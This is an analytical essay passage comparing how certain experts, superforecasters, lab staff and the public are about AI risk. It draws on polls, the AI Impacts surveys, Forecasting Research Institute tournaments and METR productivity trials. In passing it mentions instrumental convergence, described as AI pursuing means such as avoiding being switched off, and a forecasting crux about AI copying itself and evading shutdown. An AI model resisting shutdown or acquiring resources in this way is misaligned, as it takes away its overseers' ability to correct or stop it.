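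Experts can also be badly placed to judge how other people live with AI, a subject the public is closer to. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that nearly 80 percent of experts thought Americans interacted with AI several times a day or more. Only 27 percent of American adults said they did. Some of the others were probably using AI without noticing, so the experts may have been less wrong than the gap suggests.

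### Is the public doubtful, worried or sure that AI is bad?

The public is worried about AI and many people are unsure about it, but the polls provide much less evidence that most people are confidently negative. In Pew's survey, 51 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15 percent of experts. But another 38 percent of adults were equally concerned and excited, and a third of adults could not say whether AI was more likely to harm or benefit them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview of American and British polls, reports that people were perhaps more concerned than optimistic, that many had mixed feelings, and that results varied from survey to survey.

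Some of that variation comes from the answer choices. In 2024, the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* reported that 52 percent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 45 percent thought the reverse, and 3 percent answered "don't know" or neither. The choices did not include risks and benefits being about equal. In Great Britain in November 2023, the Office for National Statistics' *Public opinions and social trends, Great Britain* reported that 46 percent chose equal benefits and risks and 26 percent saw more risks. Differences between the two populations might account for part of this gap. But without the middle answer, many of the British respondents who chose it would have had to pick a side, and the public would have looked more negative and more certain.

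King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 57 percent of the British public expected widespread unemployment in a 2026 poll. Desmarais (2026), in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*, quotes the finding that people were watching AI "with more fear than excitement". Worries seem to have grown in recent years, while hopes have stayed about the same. Institute of Translation and Interpreting (2025) summarises a repeated British survey about particular uses of AI, such as cancer detection. Benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six technologies examined in 2022/23, but for only three in the later survey.

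The King's poll is unusually relevant to the trough because it included employers, a plausible middle-distance group who rely on AI products without building them. According to Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, the researchers questioned 500 employers, 2,000 members of the public, 1,000 university students and 1,000 young people. Among employers, 48 percent expected AI to leave at least as many jobs as before, against 17 percent of the public. Employers may have had reason to be more hopeful, since they can gain from a technology that eliminates their employees' jobs.

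Scientists who use AI in their own research are at a similar distance but lean negative. BizPac Review's *Scientists feel super negative about AI, new poll finds* (2026) reports a survey by the journal Nature in which almost 48 percent of 1,907 scientists felt negative about AI, 30 percent positive and 22 percent neutral. Almost 60 percent thought they would fall behind if they did not use AI tools. If both the hopeful employers and the unhappy scientists are very sure of their views, they fit Collins's later remark that science looks more decisively perfect or wrong from further away. But neither result shows how sure they were, and a feeling about AI isn't a prediction that someone could be more or less certain of.

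In the most recent of these surveys, University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) questioned 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that they still saw both risks and benefits. Most Americans do not dismiss AI as a fad. Yam told Wiblin that 21 percent of the public thought people were overstating how big a deal AI is, while 36 percent thought people were understating it. She also noticed that many people mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* when Pew asked an open question about risks. Someone who gets a picture of AI from a film may hold it quite firmly without having followed any of the research.

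The public also distrusts the people who build AI. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that a panel of American adults, surveyed from 2023 to 2025, viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was a belief that AI research was causing unintended consequences, which the scientists in Bao's survey also expected. This suspicion makes the public a poor example of uninvolved outsiders, because while some people probably resemble the shopkeeper who has never thought about missiles, others are closer to Goldwater.

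UCL's researchers tended to assume that people distrusted AI because they knew little about it, an Ada Lovelace Institute researcher told Communications of the ACM. Tully and colleagues generally found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, so teaching people more about AI would not necessarily make them trust it more.

*UK Compass*, a 2026 report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, makes the strongest case that the public is confident in its views on AI. It opens with the claim that the public "has already made up its mind on AI", and reports overwhelming support for more active regulation. However, being unsure what AI will do can itself be a reason to firmly support regulation.

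## Surveys that compare groups inside and around AI research

Comparing researchers with the public leaves out the middle of MacKenzie's curve. A few surveys have compared groups nearer the middle, such as academics and industry engineers, or asked large numbers of researchers for probabilities.

### Safety researchers, academics and engineers

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed safety researchers, academics and people in industry. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. The published percentages suggest that only 86 gave an occupation: about 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and a few others. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey.

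Many of the experts knew little about AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. (Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) A third were as unfamiliar with the alignment problem. However, 41 percent also knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a textbook topic in machine learning, so not knowing a specialised term doesn't mean someone is ignorant of the field.

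Field then asked how far people agreed with nine statements, based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. These are the average answers to six of them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
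| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The most common objections were that the risks are overstated (43 percent agreed) and that AGI is too far away (42 percent). Yet 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of respondents must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

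On six of the nine statements, the safety researchers' average was further from the neutral 3 than either of the other groups'. An average near 3 can also come from strong opinions on both sides, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the safety researchers were the surest. Across all respondents, the answers about turning AIs off had a standard deviation of 1.32, close to the 1.41 that would result if equal numbers had chosen each of the five options. Many people had clearly taken a side, even though the academics' average was almost neutral. The safety group was also only eight people, mostly from one fellowship, so it can't represent safety researchers in general.

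### Less worried or more certain?

People who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Of those unfamiliar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 41 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 15 percent of those familiar with it. But the relationship was often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation.

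Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. The scepticism could also come first, because someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to read about it.

None of this shows that the less familiar respondents were more certain, because a person can agree hesitantly that we can always turn AIs off. The share of people choosing "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" would be a rough measure of certainty, but Field's comparisons by familiarity combine "agree" with "strongly agree".

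Field also randomly assigned each person in the survey one of four short readings, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Field took this as a sign that experts hold one of two settled views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Firm views would explain the result, but so would the small sample, since only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 for each text. Kestin and Soares did find a shift in opinion at Harvard, but their audience had chosen to attend and heard a whole talk.

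### How widely researchers' probabilities differ

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much higher numbers. Between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

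AI Impacts also asked everyone to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. About two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome. In a summary, AI Impacts wrote that there were "few confident optimists or pessimists".

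That fairly describes how researchers weighed good outcomes against bad, but it describes their views on extinction less well. A median of 5 percent means at least half of them gave 5 percent or less, which is an entropy of at most 0.29 bits. Those researchers were fairly sure that AI would not cause extinction, even if they took the possibility seriously.

The survey can't show whether this certainty varied with distance from the work. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, pointed out that AI Impacts had not asked how much safety work people did. Industry researchers were also underrepresented. In samples AI Impacts checked, they were only 61 percent as common among people who replied as among those who didn't. The median answer was at least 5 percent among both industry and academic respondents, but medians don't show which group was more certain.

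These answers are also three years old. AI Impacts has since released a 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Answers that change with the wording

AI Impacts randomly gave people different versions of its questions to test how much the form of a question mattered. One topic was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some people named the year by which they saw a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of this, and others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The chance reached 50 percent after 17 years in the first group's forecasts and after 34 years in the second group's.

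AI Impacts found an even larger gap between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about occupations. Machines were forecast to have an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but not every occupation until 2116. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they noted that people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

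Wording made less difference to the answers about extinction. The median was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in general, but 10 percent for the narrower claim that loss of control would be the cause, which should have been no higher. That gap could be due to chance, because the shares of respondents who answered at least 10 percent were close, at 47 percent for the general question and 51 percent for the narrower one.

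The 17-year gap is better evidence of unsettled belief. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions, and people with a firm date in mind would have given compatible answers in either format. Many respondents had probably never settled on a date and worked one out on the spot, a kind of doubt that entropy would not measure.

A researcher could test for a trough by giving both versions to lab engineers, economists and commentators and comparing how much each group's answers shift. If the middle-distance group has the firmest views, its answers should shift least. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

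The definition of a catastrophe matters too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They thought that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars. Someone could easily expect such a loss while thinking extinction very unlikely, so these estimates are not necessarily more pessimistic than a 5 percent chance of extinction with no deadline, even though they sound far more alarming.

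### The dispute over asking for forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, object to using researchers as forecasters. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and they argue that its extinction question doesn't allow for other ways of describing people's concerns. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a related suspicion about AI Impacts' funding. The organization has received money from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement, some of whom have also paid for campaigns about existential risk.

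The UCL team's objection is fair if applied only to the extinction question, but AI Impacts also asked about much else. It presented eleven worrying scenarios, and 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. Misinformation was also among the most common worries in the UCL survey, so the two surveys agree more than the dispute suggests.

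AI Impacts answered its critics in its *FAQ* in October 2025, after the UCL team's first report but before the 2026 paper. Grace defends asking for guesses there by arguing that any policy on AI already depends on guesses about the future. People had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and even rough probabilities were enough to disprove this.

Grace also defends the sample. AI Impacts offered people $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people already worried about it. Fifteen percent replied, compared with about 4 percent in the UCL analysis. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent, so people who took part because they were worried can't have produced that figure. Grace criticises the UCL team for leaving out a fifth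 of the completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form.

AI Impacts acknowledges that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and that some respondents may have had disasters other than extinction in mind. Its data are still more useful for studying the trough because it has published the anonymised answers. Anyone can use them to calculate the entropy of each person's answers, which isn't possible with the UCL survey. A fair comparison would still need outsiders to answer the same questions.

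### Confidence about scaling

Researchers can also sound confident about what AI will not do. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). In its survey of 475 people, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Most respondents were academics, and 19 percent worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

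How sure the respondents were depends on what they meant by "unlikely". One AI Impacts question used the word for probabilities from 10 to 40 percent, and someone at 40 percent is almost completely unsure.

AI has improved a great deal since then. The society's panel of 24 researchers found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

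The 76 percent may still be right, because a model that can do a day's programming may fall short of AGI, and some respondents might not count newer training methods as scaling up current approaches. But anyone who answered "very unlikely" because models lost track of long tasks now has less reason to be so sure. In Field's survey, safety researchers were the group most inclined to think existing methods could produce AGI.

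### The missing groups

Lab staff matter most to the left side of the curve, but nobody appears to have published a survey of how sure they are about AI risk. The closest substitute is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They asked whether AI would automate AI research and whether the path to that point was clear.

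Most of the current lab researchers thought it was. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles, while the former lab researchers had mixed views. This is some evidence against the left side of MacKenzie's curve, because if doubt is highest among producers, the current lab researchers should have sounded less sure than the academics. But there were only seven current lab researchers, and an AI system sorted everyone's answers into categories that did not measure confidence. The current lab researchers could also be sure about how AI will develop but unsure what will result. One compared self-improving AI to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole that nobody can see past.

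Interviewees explained the divide in several ways. A former lab researcher said that people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the idea of runaway self-improvement risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical interviewees said that companies have reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of them through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of which explanations people give than of how common each view is.

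There is even less evidence about the middle of the curve. No published survey seems to have asked economists, philosophers or cognitive scientists the same questions about AI risk as lab engineers and reported how sure each group was. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) includes economists, but alongside computer scientists and other experts. For computer scientists more broadly, Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 professors by the Generation Lab, a polling firm. Twenty percent were extremely optimistic about where AI would end up and 2 percent were extremely pessimistic, while most of the rest chose a milder answer. Without lab engineers' answers to the same question, we can't tell whether the professors were more or less sure than the engineers.

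### How beliefs affect which group people join

Even in complete surveys, differences between groups may have existed before anyone took up the work, because people partly choose their group based on what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is more likely to go into safety research. Someone who expects it to transform the world may join a lab, and interviewees told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to do so. Someone who thinks the whole subject is hype may become known as a critic.

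Self-selection could even create a trough by itself. Suppose 1,000 graduates all had the same training. One hundred think the chance of catastrophe is 90 percent, 800 think it is 30 percent and 100 think it is 2 percent. Half of each extreme group become commentators because they have a strong message, and everyone else goes into research. The commentators then have an average entropy of 0.31 bits and the researchers 0.82, although nobody has changed their mind and distance from the work has had no effect.

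People also select themselves when they decide whether to take part in a study. Kestin and Soares's audience at Harvard had chosen to come, and their median answer before the talk was roughly ten times the AI authors' 5 percent, although the questions and dates also differed. Surveys of researchers may lean the other way, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

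A researcher could separate the effects of choosing a job from those of doing it by asking students for their probability estimates before they start work and again several years later. If future commentators are already more certain than their classmates, self-selection explains at least part of the trough. If they start out equally unsure and only later become more certain than the engineers, their work or the people around them are a more likely cause. The researcher would also need to follow up with people who leave the labs, because those who stay may be the ones whose views fit best there.

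## Forecasts that record how unsure each person is

In a forecasting exercise, people give probabilities or ranges for questions that have a deadline and written rules for settling them. A range shows how unsure each person is, and after the deadline the organisers can check who came closest. Most surveys record an opinion only once, and nobody checks later whether it was right. Much of the forecasting evidence about AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also ran a trial in which several groups predicted a result that METR then measured.

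### The 2022 persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions. The others were specialists in AI or in other possible causes of catastrophe, such as nuclear war and pandemics. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants forecast first alone, then with people from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

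Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Months of structured debate hardly narrowed the gap. Fatigue may partly explain this, since at least one participant later admitted arguing less than they had meant to.

The superforecasters were less worried and more certain than the specialists, with an entropy of 0.04 bits compared with 0.19. Group medians are less misleading here than group averages because entropy rises with probability below 50 percent. Unless some people answered close to 100 percent, the person with the median probability also has the median entropy. The superforecasters were even more certain about nearer dates. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives their forecast for extinction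 from AI by 2030 as 0.0001 percent, or one in a million.

If superforecasters count as distant from AI research, certainty grew with distance, as Collins would expect. But they are unusual outsiders, because they had spent months on the subject, unlike the shopkeeper, and most had no rival technology to defend, unlike Goldwater. The typical AI specialist also thought extinction unlikely, giving it a 3 percent chance.

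### What the two sides disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project from April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The entropy of the first forecast is 0.72 bits, and that of the second is 0.01 bits. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the size of the gap can't be generalised to specialists and superforecasters as a whole.

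Participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. One was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. By the participants' own estimates, one of the best cruxes would narrow the twenty-point gap between the two sides by only about one percentage point. Neither side moved much towards the other during the study. Rosenberg (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, interprets this result as showing the limits of this kind of collaboration.

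The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. So the sceptics were nearly certain only that AI would not cause one kind of catastrophe within one particular century. Someone who heard only their 0.12 percent forecast would have assumed they thought AI was safe.

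### How the short-range AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. AI was different. Both groups underestimated its progress, and superforecasters did so by more, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains. These are the probabilities they had given to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

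| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On these questions, people further from AI research were both more certain and less accurate. The superforecasters were more confident that progress would be slower, and their forecasts were further off.

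Four questions are a weak test, though. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so a single mistake about the pace could have spoiled every answer. Anyone inclined to expect rapid progress will also score well when progress is rapid, whether or not they understand it. A better test of whether the specialists knew more, or just expected faster progress, would include questions on which AI did worse than expected.

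### The expert panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is an attempt to follow the same people for three years. It includes superforecasters, members of the public and four kinds of expert. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Economists and policy staff are plausible members of the middle-distance group, so the panel could come close to testing the trough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences in belief between the four professions. This is evidence against a large effect of distance on what experts expect, but it does not show how sure they are.

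An early mistake shows how easily readers can misjudge certainty even from numbers. In one question, panellists predicted how their colleagues would later judge the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as the chances of different scenarios, then corrected the launch post after a reader objected. Under the first description, a panellist who was sure that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid progress" would have seemed unsure, because the answer would have read as a 25 percent chance of rapid progress.

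Panellists have changed their views by different amounts since the panel began. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey wave from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from nine months before. The question asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters started lower than the experts, but on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. The public's average may have stayed stable because people held firm beliefs or because many weren't following the news.

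In the same wave, all three groups predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. Their medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. All three groups had expected about that much progress to take until the end of 2026, so the error here had little to do with their distance from the research.

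### How wide the ranges are

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also separates each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Each accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts. Many of the experts are therefore unsure themselves, and the variation doesn't come only from confident people who disagree with each other.

Comparing the widths of the groups' ranges is harder, because the summaries mostly give medians for superforecasters and the public. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the expert's middle date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, so the middle half of the range is 26 years wide. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 40 percent, which is half of 80. Superforecasters had a middle date of 2047, but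 that doesn't show whether their ranges were narrower.

One question from the next wave, in May and June 2026, allows a partial comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. Assuming such an event occurs by 2050, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50 percent chance that it would come by 2035, so their ranges were equally wide between those two points.

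They also gave the probability that such an event would happen by 2050. The medians were 62 percent for experts, 70 for superforecasters and 35 for the public, with entropies of 0.96, 0.88 and 0.93 bits. The public thought the event more unlikely than likely, unlike the two better-informed groups, but seemed about as unsure. These medians could hide people who are much surer, since members of a group may fall on both sides of 50 percent. Still, the figures don't suggest that certainty rises steadily with distance.

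Panellists' certainty about a larger catastrophe depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would improve. The median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow, and at 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The entropy rises from 0.14 bits to 0.47 bits, even though the same experts were answering about the same disaster. If a survey let each group imagine its own pace of progress, researchers could mistake such a difference in certainty for a difference in temperament.

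The tenth wave included questions about benefits. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a ten-year jump in life expectancy among the possible gains from rapid progress. Panellists who see a serious chance of catastrophe under rapid progress can also expect a good world if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

### A trial of AI tools with a measured answer

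*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial of AI coding tools. The trial concerned productivity, not catastrophe, but its forecasts could be checked against results. In it, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed real bugs and features that needed work, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task.

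The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The economists were mostly academics and doctoral students, while the machine-learning group included staff at leading AI companies. They received a detailed description of the study and a payment of up to 50 or 100 dollars that depended on accuracy. The last two columns below convert the forecasts into minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

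| Who | Change in time | Minutes with AI | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, before | 24% less | 76 | 43 |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less | 80 | 39 |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 62 | 57 |
| Economists | 39% less | 61 | 58 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 | |

The developers, machine-learning experts and economists all expected AI to save time, but it made the work take longer. Whether their errors grew with distance depends on how distance is measured. The developers knew the code, and their forecasts were more accurate than those of the experts who had never worked on it. But the machine-learning experts were closest to AI research, and their forecasts were worse than the developers' and about as bad as the economists'. The developers were only users of AI, and fewer than half had tried Cursor, the main tool in the study, before.

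Working closely with the code did give the developers some knowledge. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with how long tasks took, and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to help most. But they misjudged the average effect, and using the tools hardly corrected their estimates. Developers never do the same task both with and without AI, so they could not compare the two directly. In Becker and colleagues' screen recordings, developers using AI spent less time writing code and more time prompting, waiting and checking, which may well have felt like progress.

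Becker and colleagues call these "confident predictions", but they did not measure confidence. Each outside expert gave a single number, with no range. An economist who guessed 39 percent but would not have been surprised by zero was less overconfident than one who was sure of 39 percent. The trial provides good evidence of shared error but almost no evidence of how uncertain each expert was, which is what MacKenzie's vertical axis shows.

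The result was itself uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent more time. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, found a 66 to 79 percent probability of a slowdown, but so much variation that large speed-ups were also compatible with the data. But even if the true effect had been zero, the outside experts' average guess would have been wrong by nearly 40 percentage points.

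### What METR found later

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the newcomers, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks the real saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial was therefore losing the developers and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour.

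METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who produce this kind of knowledge, reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup. They had watched earlier participants misjudge their own speed, and METR leans weakly towards this as the explanation for their lower estimates. It also allows that its staff may give too much weight to their own finding, or do work that AI helps with less. As in the missile programme, people who knew how the figures were produced made more modest claims, although a low estimate doesn't necessarily mean that the person is unsure of it.

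A third design doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. No group worked without AI, but the result makes the 2025 slowdown a poor guide to current tools. The economists' forecast may fit some developers today, but it was wrong about early 2025, the period they had been asked to predict.

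### From scored questions to unscored ones

Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve in 2022, and machine-learning experts overestimated it in 2025. These records are weak evidence of how well either group estimates the chance of extinction, because a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI improves but right that people will keep it under control, or the reverse.

The panel's experts thought catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely if progress is rapid rather than slow. If the tournament's superforecasters had assumed slow progress throughout, multiplying their 0.38 percent by five would give 1.9 percent, still below the AI specialists' 3 percent. The definitions of disaster differ, and the superforecasters had presumably given rapid progress some weight already, so the right correction is probably smaller. The weak cruxes of 2023 also suggest that most of the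 disagreement about this century would remain even if everyone agreed on the pace.

Errors in short-range forecasts bear on how certain anyone should be. Suppose a superforecaster allows a 5 percent chance that their whole picture of AI is mistaken, and thinks the specialists' 3 percent would be right in that case. Their estimate should then be at least 0.15 percent, however safe AI looks on their own picture. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal that AI systems went on to win, so a 5 percent allowance seems modest. By the same reasoning, people who put the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent should lower their estimates to allow for being wrong.

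Reaching 2100 without an AI extinction would do little to settle the remaining disagreement between the specialists and the superforecasters. The specialists gave that outcome a 97 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.62 percent, so it would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

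## What lab staff and outside commentators say in public

Most people learn what AI researchers think from resignations, interviews and social media posts rather than from surveys or forecasting tournaments. Like case reports in medicine, these statements can show that a view exists and suggest why someone holds it, but not how common it is. One advantage they have over surveys is that people explain in their own words what they are and aren't sure of.

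### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI, so he counts as a producer by almost any definition. In his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes another line, in which he predicted that AI models "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". Coxon expressed no doubt about what AI would be able to do, but he wrote only that it "could" cause extinction.

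He was more guarded in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would make companies do later. He also called the word "doom" "kind of silly". By then the post had more than 115 million views, and presumably few of its readers saw the interview.

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. The xenotransplantation researchers Brown and Michael studied instead sounded more hopeful in public than in private. If Coxon is right, the hedges in an AI executive's interview may reflect a wish to sound sensible as much as real doubt.

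Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The reply was emphatic, but the estimate leaves plenty of room for doubt. Any probability between 10 and 90 percent has an entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of at least 0.47 bits, compared with 0.29 bits for the 5 percent that the typical researcher gave AI Impacts. Hubinger also described the risk from existing models as "low", according to GDN Online, but was worried that the technology might soon improve itself.

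Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, compares Hubinger's figure with the 10 percent chance that researchers typically gave, in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, of a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI. The numbers are close, but Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years and the survey question had no deadline, so Hubinger is much more worried than the typical respondent.

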